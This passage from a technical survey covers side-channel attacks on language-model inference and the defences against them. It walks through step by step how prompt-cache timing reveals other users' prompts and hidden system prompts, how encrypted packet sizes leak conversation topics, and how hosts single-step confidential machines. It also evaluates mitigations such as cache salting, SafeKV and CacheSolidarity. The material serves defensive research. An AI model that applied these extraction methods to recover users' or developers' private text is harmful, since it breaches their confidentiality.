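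Lee and colleagues say the other three models passed their test for whether rebuilding can keep up, but by their own figures Gemma 3 12B fails it, because the GPU could use up 16.6 replicas per second and the server could again rebuild only 13.6. OTRO still worked well for this model on long prompts, probably because prefill slows down as the prompt grows. On 100,000-word prompts, the unprotected server averaged about 10,300 tokens per second, which would use up only 10.4 replicas per second.

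### Memory and processor time

The replicas take up 1.2 to 2.4 GB, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues list another 1.6 to 2.9 GB as transient, which appears to be extra memory for rebuilds in progress. Storing enough replicas to handle the longest prompt without rebuilding would take 4.9 to 13.8 GB. A tree ORAM with OTRO's method of finding buckets needs only 56 to 112 MB.

A few extra gigabytes matter little on a server like the one in these tests, where the virtual machine had 300 GB of memory, but they could be a problem on a PC. Rebuilding also uses processor time that TTFT doesn't measure. The calculation of how many replicas to keep assumes at least one rebuilding thread per replica, which means 26 to 40 threads on a virtual machine with 64 virtual cores.

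### What the number of lookups reveals

OTRO hides which entries the tokenizer reads, but not the length of the prompt or the total number of lookups. To measure how much these reveal, Lee and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They assumed the attacker has the whole list and has to work out which prompt the user sent. If every prompt is equally likely, this takes log₂ 20,000, or 14.29, bits of information, each of which halves the number of candidates.

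| What the attacker knows | Bits revealed | Bits still unknown | Equivalent number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every table entry read (no ORAM) | 14.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Length and exact number of lookups | 12.69 | 1.60 | 3 |
| Length and padded number of lookups | 8.76 | 5.53 | 46 |
| Length only | 8.75 | 5.54 | 47 |

Length alone reveals 8.75 bits. The number of lookups closely follows the length, at about 3.2 per byte plus 11, but small differences in that number between prompts of equal length reveal another 3.94 bits. Together, the length and the number of lookups reduce the candidates from 20,000 to about three.

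To hide these differences, OTRO adds dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600. For example, it would raise the totals for two 100-byte prompts from 325 and 340 lookups to 1,600 each. This reduces the lookup count's contribution from 3.94 bits to 0.01. A request can need up to 1,599 dummy lookups, which took up to 91.5 milliseconds when measured separately, although OTRO can do much of this work during prefill.

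Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a conservative upper bound on what an attacker gains, because real users can type far more than 20,000 different prompts. This is reasonable for the attacker's chance of finding the exact prompt, but the lookup count could reveal more in a larger collection. Among prompts longer than 500 bytes, length alone left less than 1.10 bits of uncertainty, or about two candidates, so the count could add almost no information.

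Padding may also work less well for long prompts. A 50,000-byte prompt needs about 160,000 lookups. If another prompt of the same length needed 3% more, the difference would be 4,800 lookups, or three multiples of 1,600, and the attacker would see it despite the padding. Testing many long prompts of equal length would show how often this happens.

### Branches and merges that OTRO leaves unprotected

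The leakage figures also assume that the attacker sees nothing except the length and the number of lookups. OTRO protects only the tokenizer's tables. The tokenizer keeps the pieces of a word in a small, unprotected area of memory while it merges them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that accesses to this area can reveal each word's length and how many tokens it becomes, but they say the attacker already knows these quantities from the length of the input.

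The lengths of a prompt's individual words can reveal more than its total length. "The biopsy was positive" and "The scan was reassuring" have the same total length, but the first has words of three, six, three and eight letters, and the second has words of three, four, three and ten. Word lengths wouldn't distinguish "The biopsy was positive" from "The biopsy was negative", which has the same pattern. Over a 100-word prompt, though, the sequence of word lengths would probably be enough to pick out one prompt from the 20,000. An attacker who could observe the merging step might therefore learn much more than the 8.76 bits in the table.

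Preventing this would require a merging routine that uses a fixed amount of memory and masks every update. Lee and colleagues leave that for future work, but they did remove one shortcut that depends on the text. Llama 3.1's tokenizer normally skips merging when a whole word is already in its vocabulary, whereas OTRO makes every word go through the merging step.

OTRO also branches on secret data when it searches a bucket for the right entry. The program reads the whole bucket either way, so the branch doesn't change which data an attacker sees it read. An attacker who could monitor the processor's branch predictor might still learn something from the branch. Lee and colleagues say a conditional move would fix this, but they have not made the change.

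## Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Prefix caching can leak text even to a remote user who can only send prompts and time the replies. The leak comes from the KV cache, so flushing or partitioning processor caches does not affect it.

### How a fast reply reveals someone else's prompt

A server with prefix caching loads the matching part of a prompt from the KV cache and runs prefill only on the rest. If the prompt has *L* tokens, the first *p* of them match, prefill takes *c* per token and everything else takes *b*, then roughly

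TTFT = *b* + *c*(*L* − *p*).

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate that *c* is about 0.45 milliseconds for a version of Llama 2 70B on an Nvidia A100, while loading a stored token takes 0.22 microseconds. A match of 2,000 tokens therefore saves 0.9 seconds, which is long enough for a person to notice, but a match of one token saves less than half a millisecond.

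An attacker who suspects that someone sent a particular text can submit it and see whether the reply is fast. They can also extend a prefix they already know. Suppose a victim used a template that begins "Compose a meeting agenda for a team discussing the treatment plan for", followed by a patient's name. The attacker sends the template with different names. The right name matches more of the cached prompt, so the reply comes slightly sooner, and the attacker can move on to the next word.

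Guessing one token at a time makes the search feasible. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 2.7 × 10²⁰ four-token continuations, but this method needs at most 513,024 guesses to find the right one, and far fewer if a language model suggests likely words. The search is harder on servers that match whole blocks. vLLM uses 16-token blocks, so the attacker may have to guess up to 16 tokens at once.

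The attacker's guesses also enter the cache, so a repeated guess gets a fast reply whether or not the victim sent that text. To test the same guess again, the attacker has to wait for the entry to expire or push it out with other requests.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas and Guarnieri, 2026) found that the timing difference grows with the length of the match and the size of the model. It was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. It also shrank as the load on a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 10 to 40 requests per second, because queueing delays hid the time saved on prefill.

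### Recovering a chatbot's hidden instructions

Song and colleagues targeted system prompts, the hidden instructions that a chatbot's developer places before each user's message. They ran a chatbot using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SGLang, an open-source inference server that can match prefixes one token at a time. The attacker was on the same local network. They took the 200 target prompts from a public collection of over 350,000 synthetic system prompts, and the attacker used the rest to fine-tune a smaller model that suggested the next token.

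For each measurement, the attacker sent the chatbot an ordinary message, which made the server cache the system prompt. The attacker then sent a guess directly to the server and measured how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. Fifteen unrelated requests, sent over about five seconds, were enough to clear the cache for another attempt.

In a test on the tenth token of a prompt, classifying by a single timing identified 88% of hits but mislabelled 10% of misses as hits. Taking ten timings and requiring more than five to look like hits improved these figures to 99% and 0.3%.

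Song and colleagues report that token recovery succeeded 89.0% of the time in the full attack, with an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries per recovered token. Even among the 100 prompts where the attack worked best, it recovered an average of only 11.58 tokens, so the 89.0% is not the share of each system prompt recovered. The longest recovered passage had 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries. If every query needed its own five-second clearing step, the clearing for that passage would have taken about 14 hours.

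### Recognizing documents and similar questions

Checking for a known document is much easier, because thousands of tokens affect the response time together. Song and colleagues built a document summarizer on DeepSeek's public service and sent all its users' requests through one developer account, as such applications typically do. The attacker had a list of 200 documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and treated any reply within two seconds as a hit. The attack identified 89% of the documents the victim had uploaded, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

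The attacker learns no new text this way, but the fact that a law firm is reading a particular company's merger documents could itself be confidential.

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of these questions and five detected 95.4%. However, five probes also gave false alarms for 15.2% of questions about the same person with a different illness, so a hit is weak evidence about the diagnosis.

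### An audit of 17 commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial providers shared caches between customers. They ran the audit in September and October 2024, using prompts of 5,000 random letters so that nobody else was likely to have sent the same text.

The researchers tried to produce cache hits by sending a prompt and then another with the same first 95%. They produced misses by sending new random prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared the two distributions using a statistical test with a false-positive rate of at most one in 100 million. They repeated the test with two requests from one user, two users in one organization, and two users in different organizations.

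The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Its chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared a cache only within an organization, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Both companies had documented this.

Gu and colleagues reported the problem to the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations. The seven cases therefore show which services leaked in 2024 and can't be used to tell which ones leak now.

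They also tried to extract prompts token by token but failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token over the internet. They thought attacks like the one Song and colleagues had demonstrated were unlikely to be a real-world threat, since that attack ran without internet delays and relied on knowing what kind of prompt to expect. But they warned that filling in a known template might be easier.

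The audit can miss a detectable cache. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache from response times, even though DeepSeek's usage reports confirmed the hits. Song and colleagues detected it, probably because their documents were at least twice as long.

### What providers document in 2026

The large providers now describe how they separate prompt caches. OpenAI states that organizations do not share caches. Microsoft separates them by Azure subscription, and Google Cloud separates them by project for the Claude models it hosts. According to *Architecting secure prompt caching* (Verma and Servan-Schreiber, 2026), Anthropic isolates caches by organization or workspace. No public audit since 2024 appears to have tested these boundaries across as many providers.

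These boundaries don't protect an application's users from each other when the application sends all their requests through one account, as in the document test. OpenAI lets developers give each customer a separate cache key, which it says helps prevent "cache-hit probing", but the key is optional.

Inside such a boundary, an attacker may not need to measure response times. OpenAI reports the number of cached tokens with each response, as does Anthropic, according to its *Prompt caching*. If an application passes these counts on to its users, they can see cache hits directly. On its newer models, OpenAI caches only prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens, which prevents attacks on short prompts, but many applications begin every prompt with instructions longer than that.

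### Why constant-time model code doesn't help

Even if the model's code took exactly 0.45 milliseconds per token, whatever the text, the reply to a prompt with 2,000 matching tokens would still arrive 0.9 seconds sooner, because the cache reduces the number of tokens to process, *L* − *p*, without changing the time per token, *c*.

Constant-time code treats length as public, but with a shared cache the number of tokens left to process depends on what another user wrote. An attacker's prompt "The biopsy was positive" matches the cache in full if the victim sent the same prompt earlier, but only up to the last word if the victim sent "The biopsy was negative". The victim's two possible prompts have equal length but can give the attacker different response times, so the service fails the equal-length test. Constant-time code could slightly help the attacker by removing other variations in running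 time.

### Padding, clearing and salting

The defence has to apply to the shared cache itself. A provider can delay hits so that they take as long as misses, clear the cache after each request, or give each user a separate part of the cache.

Suppose ten users each send ten prompts, one at a time, all 100 prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, and no cache entry expires during the test. At Song and colleagues' estimate of 0.45 milliseconds per token, plus 100 milliseconds for everything else, a cache hit takes about 100 milliseconds and a miss takes 1,000.

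| Policy | Misses | Average TTFT | GPU time spent on the shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cache for everyone | 1 | 109 ms | 0.9 s |
| One cache, with hits delayed to 1,000 ms | 1 | 1,000 ms | 0.9 s |
| Cache cleared after every request | 100 | 1,000 ms | 90 s |
| Separate cache for each user | 10 | 190 ms | 9 s |

A provider that delays cache hits saves as much computation as it would with ordinary caching, but its users lose the whole gain in speed. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching cuts time to first token by up to 80%.

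A fixed delay also hides less than the example suggests, because misses vary in how long they take. If one miss in 20 takes three seconds on a busy server, an attacker will eventually notice that delayed hits never take that long. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that a provider would have to delay hits until they resembled the slowest misses. The provider would also have to stop reporting cached tokens and charging less for them. Pennas and Guarnieri cite an attack that reconstructs prompts from the order in which a server handles requests, and delaying the replies might not hide that order.

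Clearing the cache after every request stops the leak but prevents all reuse, even between turns of the same conversation. Clearing it less often leaves time for an attack. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, and each use renews them.

### How a salt separates users

Separating users costs much less in this example because each user still benefits from their own earlier prompts. vLLM supports this with a salt, a value that the server mixes into the label of the first block. Each block's label also depends on the one before it:

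*h*₁ = *H*(salt, block 1), and *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, block *i*) for later blocks,

where *H* is a hash function. If Alice and Bob have different salts, their first labels differ, and so does every label after that. Bob's copy of Alice's prompt then misses from the first token. If users can choose the salt they send, each salt must be secret, or Bob could simply use Alice's.

The salt is optional in vLLM, so a server running without it can still leak. The flaw's public CVE record, *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates its severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10.

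A salt assigned by the provider doesn't protect Alice from the provider, which could submit guesses under her salt. Verma and Servan-Schreiber describe the solution used by Tinfoil, a company that runs models in secure enclaves. The customer's software generates a secret and encrypts it so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave combines the secret with the customer's identity to make the salt. Customers who don't send a secret get a salt based on their API key, which protects them from other customers but not from Tinfoil.

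vLLM's documentation says that salting does not compromise performance. Computing the salted label takes almost no time, but the lost sharing can be expensive. In Chu and colleagues' tests, separating users increased TTFT by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama 2 13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for Llama 2 70B.

The loss from separating users' caches depends on how much of their prompts users have in common. Gu and colleagues expected it to be small because different users rarely send the same long prefix. On ShareGPT, Chu and colleagues measured 25.5% reuse between users and 7.1% within each user's own prompts, but on another set of conversations they measured 9.5% between users and 31.5% within. An application whose users share only a long, public system prompt can share that part of the cache and salt the rest.

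### Sharing only some cached text

Other schemes are designed to keep more of the sharing. Song and colleagues proposed matching at least *K* tokens at a time, which forces the attacker to guess several tokens at once. In a simulation, raising *K* from one to four reduced the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49.0% and raised the average number of queries per token, including failed attempts, from 215 to 471. The attack remained practical for predictable text, partly because a longer match is easier to detect.

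Chu and colleagues built a system called SafeKV that shares only text it classifies as harmless. Each new block starts out private. The system first searches for patterns such as phone numbers, then uses a small language model to look for less obvious personal details, and sends any unclear cases to the main model. These checks run in the background, so a slow check delays sharing but not the reply.

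With conversations containing personal data, complete separation made the time to first token 50.4% longer than full sharing for Qwen3-235B and 118% longer for DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV reduced these increases to 11.7% and 34.3%. Across all the workloads tested, SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of complete separation.

On average, SafeKV prevented the attacker from reliably telling cache hits from misses in more than 94% of test periods. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple requests, but its accuracy fell to around 50% on longer prompts where earlier text determined what was sensitive.

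As a backup, SafeKV makes a block private again if its pattern of use looks suspicious. It divides the number of different users by the number of hits, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a high or a low ratio should trigger the change. In the test, a low ratio triggered it, and the attacker could then only guess at random. An attacker who sent each guess from a different account would keep the ratio high and might avoid detection.

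CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and Guarnieri built on vLLM, records who created each cached block and doesn't try to judge what is sensitive. When a second user's prompt matches the beginning of someone else's, the server marks the point where the match ends. Later users can reuse the cached blocks up to that point, but only the owner can reuse the blocks beyond it.

In the treatment-plan example, suppose the patient is Maria and the attacker first tries "Alice". The server reuses the template and marks its end. When the attacker then tries "Maria", the server recomputes everything after the template, so the correct name takes as long as a wrong one. In a test with 20 guesses, the correct guess, which was the ninth, stood out clearly on an unprotected server but not at all with CacheSolidarity.

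CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than complete separation, and its average time to first token was within about 5% to 10% of that under full sharing. The checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request. Pennas and Guarnieri did not report throughput and ran the comparison at one request per second.

The guarantee doesn't cover a correct first guess. Pennas and Guarnieri consider this a problem mainly when there are few possible secrets. If there are only two, such as a positive or negative result, one guess is enough, because a miss also reveals the answer. An attacker checking for a known document also submits the correct text on the first attempt, so CacheSolidarity would not stop this attack unless an earlier request had already marked the text. Separate salts would stop it if the application gave each user their own.

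## What an attacker can still observe when cache accesses are hidden

Residual leakage, meaning what an attacker can still infer once a defence is in place, depends on the attacker. An oblivious tokenizer hides its table reads from a malicious host. It does not hinder someone on the user's Wi-Fi network, who could never see those reads but can measure the encrypted reply as it arrives. Sending equal-sized packets at a fixed rate would stop the Wi-Fi observer but not the host.

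*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage by how much it improves an attacker's guess. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to report a positive or a negative biopsy. A blind guess is right half the time, so an attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 25 percentage points. If nine in ten biopsies are negative, always guessing "negative" is right 90% of the time, so an attacker who is right 92% of the time has learned very little.

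The table shows how the three defences affect the signals that remain after a program hides its cache accesses.

| Signal | Constant-time code | Cache flushing | Access-pattern masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply length | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Time per decoding step | Removes differences caused by the text | No effect | No effect |
| Page faults | Makes them the same for texts of equal length | No effect | Hides only the reads it covers |
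| Performance counters | Equalizes ordinary counts but not speculative leaks | No effect | Hides little, because branches also affect the counts |
| Single-stepping | Leaves only a public sequence of instructions | Fails, because the host can look before the flush | Hides only the reads it covers |
| Patterns in encrypted memory | Does not hide them | No effect | Does not hide them by itself |

### Reply length and timing

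Web encryption hides a packet's contents but adds only a constant amount to its size, so when a service streams its reply one token at a time, packet sizes reveal the length of each token. Some services put several tokens in one packet or split tokens across packets. *NetEcho* (2025) groups such packets using the steady gaps between decoding steps, then estimates token lengths from the packet sizes.

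In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognize a topic from the packet sizes and timing of encrypted replies. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted replies. On a scale where random guessing scores about 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%, the best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, classifiers scored 98.6% using only packet sizes and 76.7% using only timing.

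The researchers also estimated how the attack would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find at least 5% to 20% of these conversations without a single false alarm. This projection is fragile because the published figures are consistent with a test of about 2,340 unrelated questions, which is too few to measure such a low rate of false alarms. If that test had produced one false alarm while the eavesdropper caught 20% of the target conversations, the projected share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering would have been only 4.5%.

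None of the defences that McDonald and Bar Or tested removed the leak. Adding random text to each packet reduced the score for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted this defence. Sending five tokens at a time worked well for most models, but the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was still 94.8%. Injecting fake packets reduced that model's score to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

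The total length of a reply can also leak information. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack that inferred the target language of a translation from the number of output tokens. A server could round every reply up to a multiple of 256 tokens by sending dummy packets at the end. At 10 milliseconds per token, this would keep the connection open for about 1.3 seconds longer on average, but the user would already have the real text. The host might still see when the model stopped running, unless the server also ran it for the dummy tokens.

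In a dense model, the time per decoding step reveals little beyond the number of tokens. With early exit or speculative decoding, the timing depends on the text unless the model always does the maximum amount of work.

### Page faults and the time between them

Page faults can reveal which code a program runs as well as which data it reads. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* gives the example of a program that calls one of two functions depending on a secret. If the functions are on different pages, a host that blocks access to both pages learns the secret from which page faults first. A tokenizer with oblivious tables could leak in the same way if its merging code branched to different pages for different words.

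Even if every secret produces the same sequence of faults, the time between faults can leak information when the work done there takes longer for some secrets. The T-Time attack measures this time. According to *T-time attack analysis*, the attack worked against vulnerable libraries, whose maintainers then fixed them, while Intel replied that no further action was required. The attack requires the host to give the virtual machine a fixed core and hold the processor's frequency steady, which a malicious operator can do. Hiding addresses would not stop T-Time, but fully constant-time code would, provided its instructions also take the same time for any data.

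### Running a confidential machine one instruction at a time

A host that can interrupt a virtual machine after every instruction gets a much more detailed trace. According to Kodalapura, an Intel security engineer, Intel's researchers found while TDX was being designed that a host could do this. Intel therefore added a countermeasure to the TDX module, the Intel-signed software that manages confidential machines on the host's behalf.

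Attackers have bypassed this countermeasure twice. In 2024, *TDXdown* showed that an attacker could distort the module's measurement of elapsed time so that it failed to detect the interruptions. The paper also showed that the countermeasure itself leaked the number of instructions the virtual machine had executed. Intel's security notice *TDXDown* (2024) rated the first problem 2.5 out of 10 for severity and announced a fix in version 1.5.06 of the module. It described instruction counting as outside the countermeasure's scope.

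Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues then defeated the improved countermeasure in *TDXploit* (2025). They used their own virtual machine to infer the countermeasure's internal state, then predicted and manipulated its behaviour. Their single-stepping was more than 99.99% accurate, better than without the countermeasure. They also found that the host could use the processor's flush instruction to detect cached data anywhere in a confidential machine's memory. Combining the two methods, they recovered the secret behind a one-time login code from a single trace.

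Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, so single-stepping through a routine with a million instructions would take about an hour. An attacker would probably trace a tokenizer by its page faults and single-step only a few short passages. Zhang and colleagues made a similar choice on AMD hardware. Their task normally took 0.46 milliseconds, but it took 0.56 seconds with page tracing and 8.67 seconds with single-stepping added.

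Flushing each embedding row immediately after reading it does not protect against single-stepping, because the host can stop the program between the read and the flush and check the cache. Constant-time code is much more resistant to single-stepping because its sequence of instructions is already public.

### Performance counters on a neighbouring thread

Processors count events such as executed instructions and branches to help programmers find slow code. On AMD's SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines, the host could read some of these counts while the virtual machine was running. According to SecurityWeek, AMD said in 2024 that SEV does not protect performance counters. AMD plans to hide them from the host on its Zen 5 processors.

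Intel's TDX turns performance counters off when a thread enters a confidential virtual machine. But on Intel's recent Emerald Rapids server chips, eight counters track the whole physical core, so the host can read them from the core's other SMT thread. One of these, which counts the small operations that make up instructions, was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key with an average error of 0.92 bits.

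Constant-time code would make such counts the same for any text of equal length. But the counter also includes operations that a processor starts speculatively and then abandons, and attackers have used these to read a confidential machine's memory at 52.6 bits per second. At that rate, reading a 500-character prompt would take about 76 seconds. This attack needs suitable code in the victim's software, but it reads the contents of memory, so hiding which addresses the tokenizer accesses wouldn't protect a prompt still in memory.

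Turning off simultaneous multithreading (SMT) prevents another thread from sharing the core. According to *Intel TDX Security and Side Channels*, a customer can verify remotely that SMT is off because the setting appears in the machine's attestation report, a signed description of its configuration.

### Patterns in encrypted memory

SEV-SNP encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, using a key and the block's address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The host can see when a block changes and when an earlier value returns, even though it can't decrypt the block.

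This undermines some constant-time code. The constant-time token selector described earlier updates `best` at every step, even if its value stays the same. If the program kept `best` in memory, a host that paused it after each step would see the ciphertext change only when the program found a new highest score. The last change would identify the chosen token. Compilers usually keep such a variable in a register, but the program still has to store the chosen token somewhere, and if it reuses the same address, storing the same token again produces the same ciphertext.

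Zhang and colleagues found that even a constant-time ORAM on SEV-SNP can leak information to a host that watches its encrypted memory. Flushing the cache wouldn't help, because it sends the data to that memory. A program can hide the pattern by mixing fresh random data into each block whenever it writes. Storing a four-byte token number with 12 random bytes, for example, would take four times as much space. AMD plans to hide ciphertexts from the host on Zen 5, but Linux's KVM hypervisor did not support this when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper.

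TDX prevents software on the host from matching repeated ciphertexts, because the host's reads return a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext (Intel, 2026). Intel describes the protection against physical attacks as partial, because someone who can watch the memory chips over time can still match repeated ciphertexts.

### Measuring leakage with SNPeek

SNPeek is an open-source tool that records page faults, cache activity, ciphertext changes and performance counters on SEV-SNP machines and trains classifiers to predict the secret from these traces. To test a tokenizer, a developer could repeatedly record it processing each of two prompts of equal length and check whether a classifier can tell the prompts apart.

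Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of program:

- The first retrieves a database entry without telling the operator which one, much like a private embedding lookup. This is where the ORAM leaked through its ciphertexts.
- The second finds the most common items in data from many people's devices. The version in Google's TensorFlow Federated software executed differently for different data, which exposed individual contributions.
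- The third runs customers' own queries on private data. A malicious query could send data to the host at 497 kilobits per second or more, simply by varying which memory it used.

The third result applies most directly to AI services that run outsiders' code in the same confidential machine as users' text. At 497 kilobits per second, malicious code could leak a 4,000-character conversation in under a tenth of a second. Making the tokenizer oblivious would not prevent this, because the malicious code leaks the text through its own memory accesses.

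SNPeek also shows that a host can use cache partitioning to make cache hits and misses easier to tell apart. On AMD processors, an L2 miss takes only about 40 cycles longer than a hit when L3 holds the data. The researchers stopped their probing data from using L3, so each miss went to main memory and the difference rose to over 700 cycles. They achieved a similar improvement with Intel's CAT.

SNPeek can show that a leak exists but cannot rule one out, because a better classifier or a different signal might succeed where its classifiers fail. It appears to have no published results for a language model.

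### How private is the GPU?

Lee and colleagues assume that a malicious host can't observe memory inside the GPU package, and current products partly support this assumption. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that encrypts data travelling between the CPU and GPU, blocks the host from reading the GPU's memory, and disables performance counters. According to Kodalapura, Intel's TDX Connect is designed to attach GPUs to confidential machines with the same level of confidentiality. But TDX's guarantees don't cover cache timing, so extending them to a GPU doesn't necessarily protect it against cache timing attacks.

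The MoEcho attack on expert routing and the SparLeak attack on sparse attention show that ordinary GPUs can leak text, but both relied on a spy program running on the victim's GPU. A customer with exclusive use of a GPU in confidential mode should be much safer, because an attacker cannot run a spy program on that GPU and its performance counters are disabled.

No published attack appears to have recovered a prompt from a GPU in confidential mode. The host may still see the size and timing of encrypted transfers, which could reveal the number of tokens or any step whose duration depends on the text. Sparse attention and expert routing are therefore safer on a dedicated confidential GPU than on a shared one, but this protection depends on hardware assumptions that few outsiders have tested.

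### Who has to fix these leaks

Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude page-fault and cache leaks from the threat models for their confidential machines. Intel told Hornetz and colleagues that their attack used "architecturally permitted observation" and that developers could prevent it in software by following Intel's guidance. Intel published that guidance, *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance*, in 2019, over three years before ChatGPT was released.

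AMD (2026) gives developers similar advice, including constant-time code and masked table scans, and warns that flushing is rarely effective on processors with SMT.

Intel's position is reasonable for the tokenizer, since developers can make its lookups oblivious and the hardware can't distinguish secret data from other data. It is less convincing for leaks the hardware creates. Intel acknowledges in its documentation that a mechanism it added to protect confidential memory can give attackers a more precise view of the cache. Application developers can't change that mechanism or stop the host from reading counters on a neighbouring thread.

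Google and Intel reviewed TDX together in 2025 and found one flaw that let a host take over a confidential machine and four that leaked the TDX module's memory. Intel has fixed all five. The review did not cover attacks that reveal memory access patterns. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) say customers must decide whether a confidential machine is trustworthy enough for their purposes. An attestation report can identify the software that is running, but a customer would have to inspect that software to learn whether its tokenizer is oblivious.

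### Detecting an attack from inside

A confidential machine might be able to detect that someone is watching it. Hornetz and colleagues suggest monitoring its performance counters for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses, but they didn't test this. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* proposes that the machine send regular progress messages to an outside party, which could treat long delays as a sign of attack.

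Delays can also occur without an attack, for example when the server is busy or the host moves the machine to other hardware. Intel's older SGX technology can notify a program when the host interrupts it, so the program can stop or take precautions. TDX has no equivalent, and the post argues that Intel should add one.

Detection may also come too late. The attack on Llama 3.2's tokenizer needs only one trace, lasting about 62 milliseconds. A monitor that checked once a second would usually detect the attack after the host had the text.

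The six-hour setup stage offers a better chance of detection, though Hornetz and colleagues describe faster methods. The host sends about 4,000 prompts, many of which repeat a single token, and the program runs about ten times slower than normal. A server that detected this pattern could restart the tokenizer and force the host to start the setup again.
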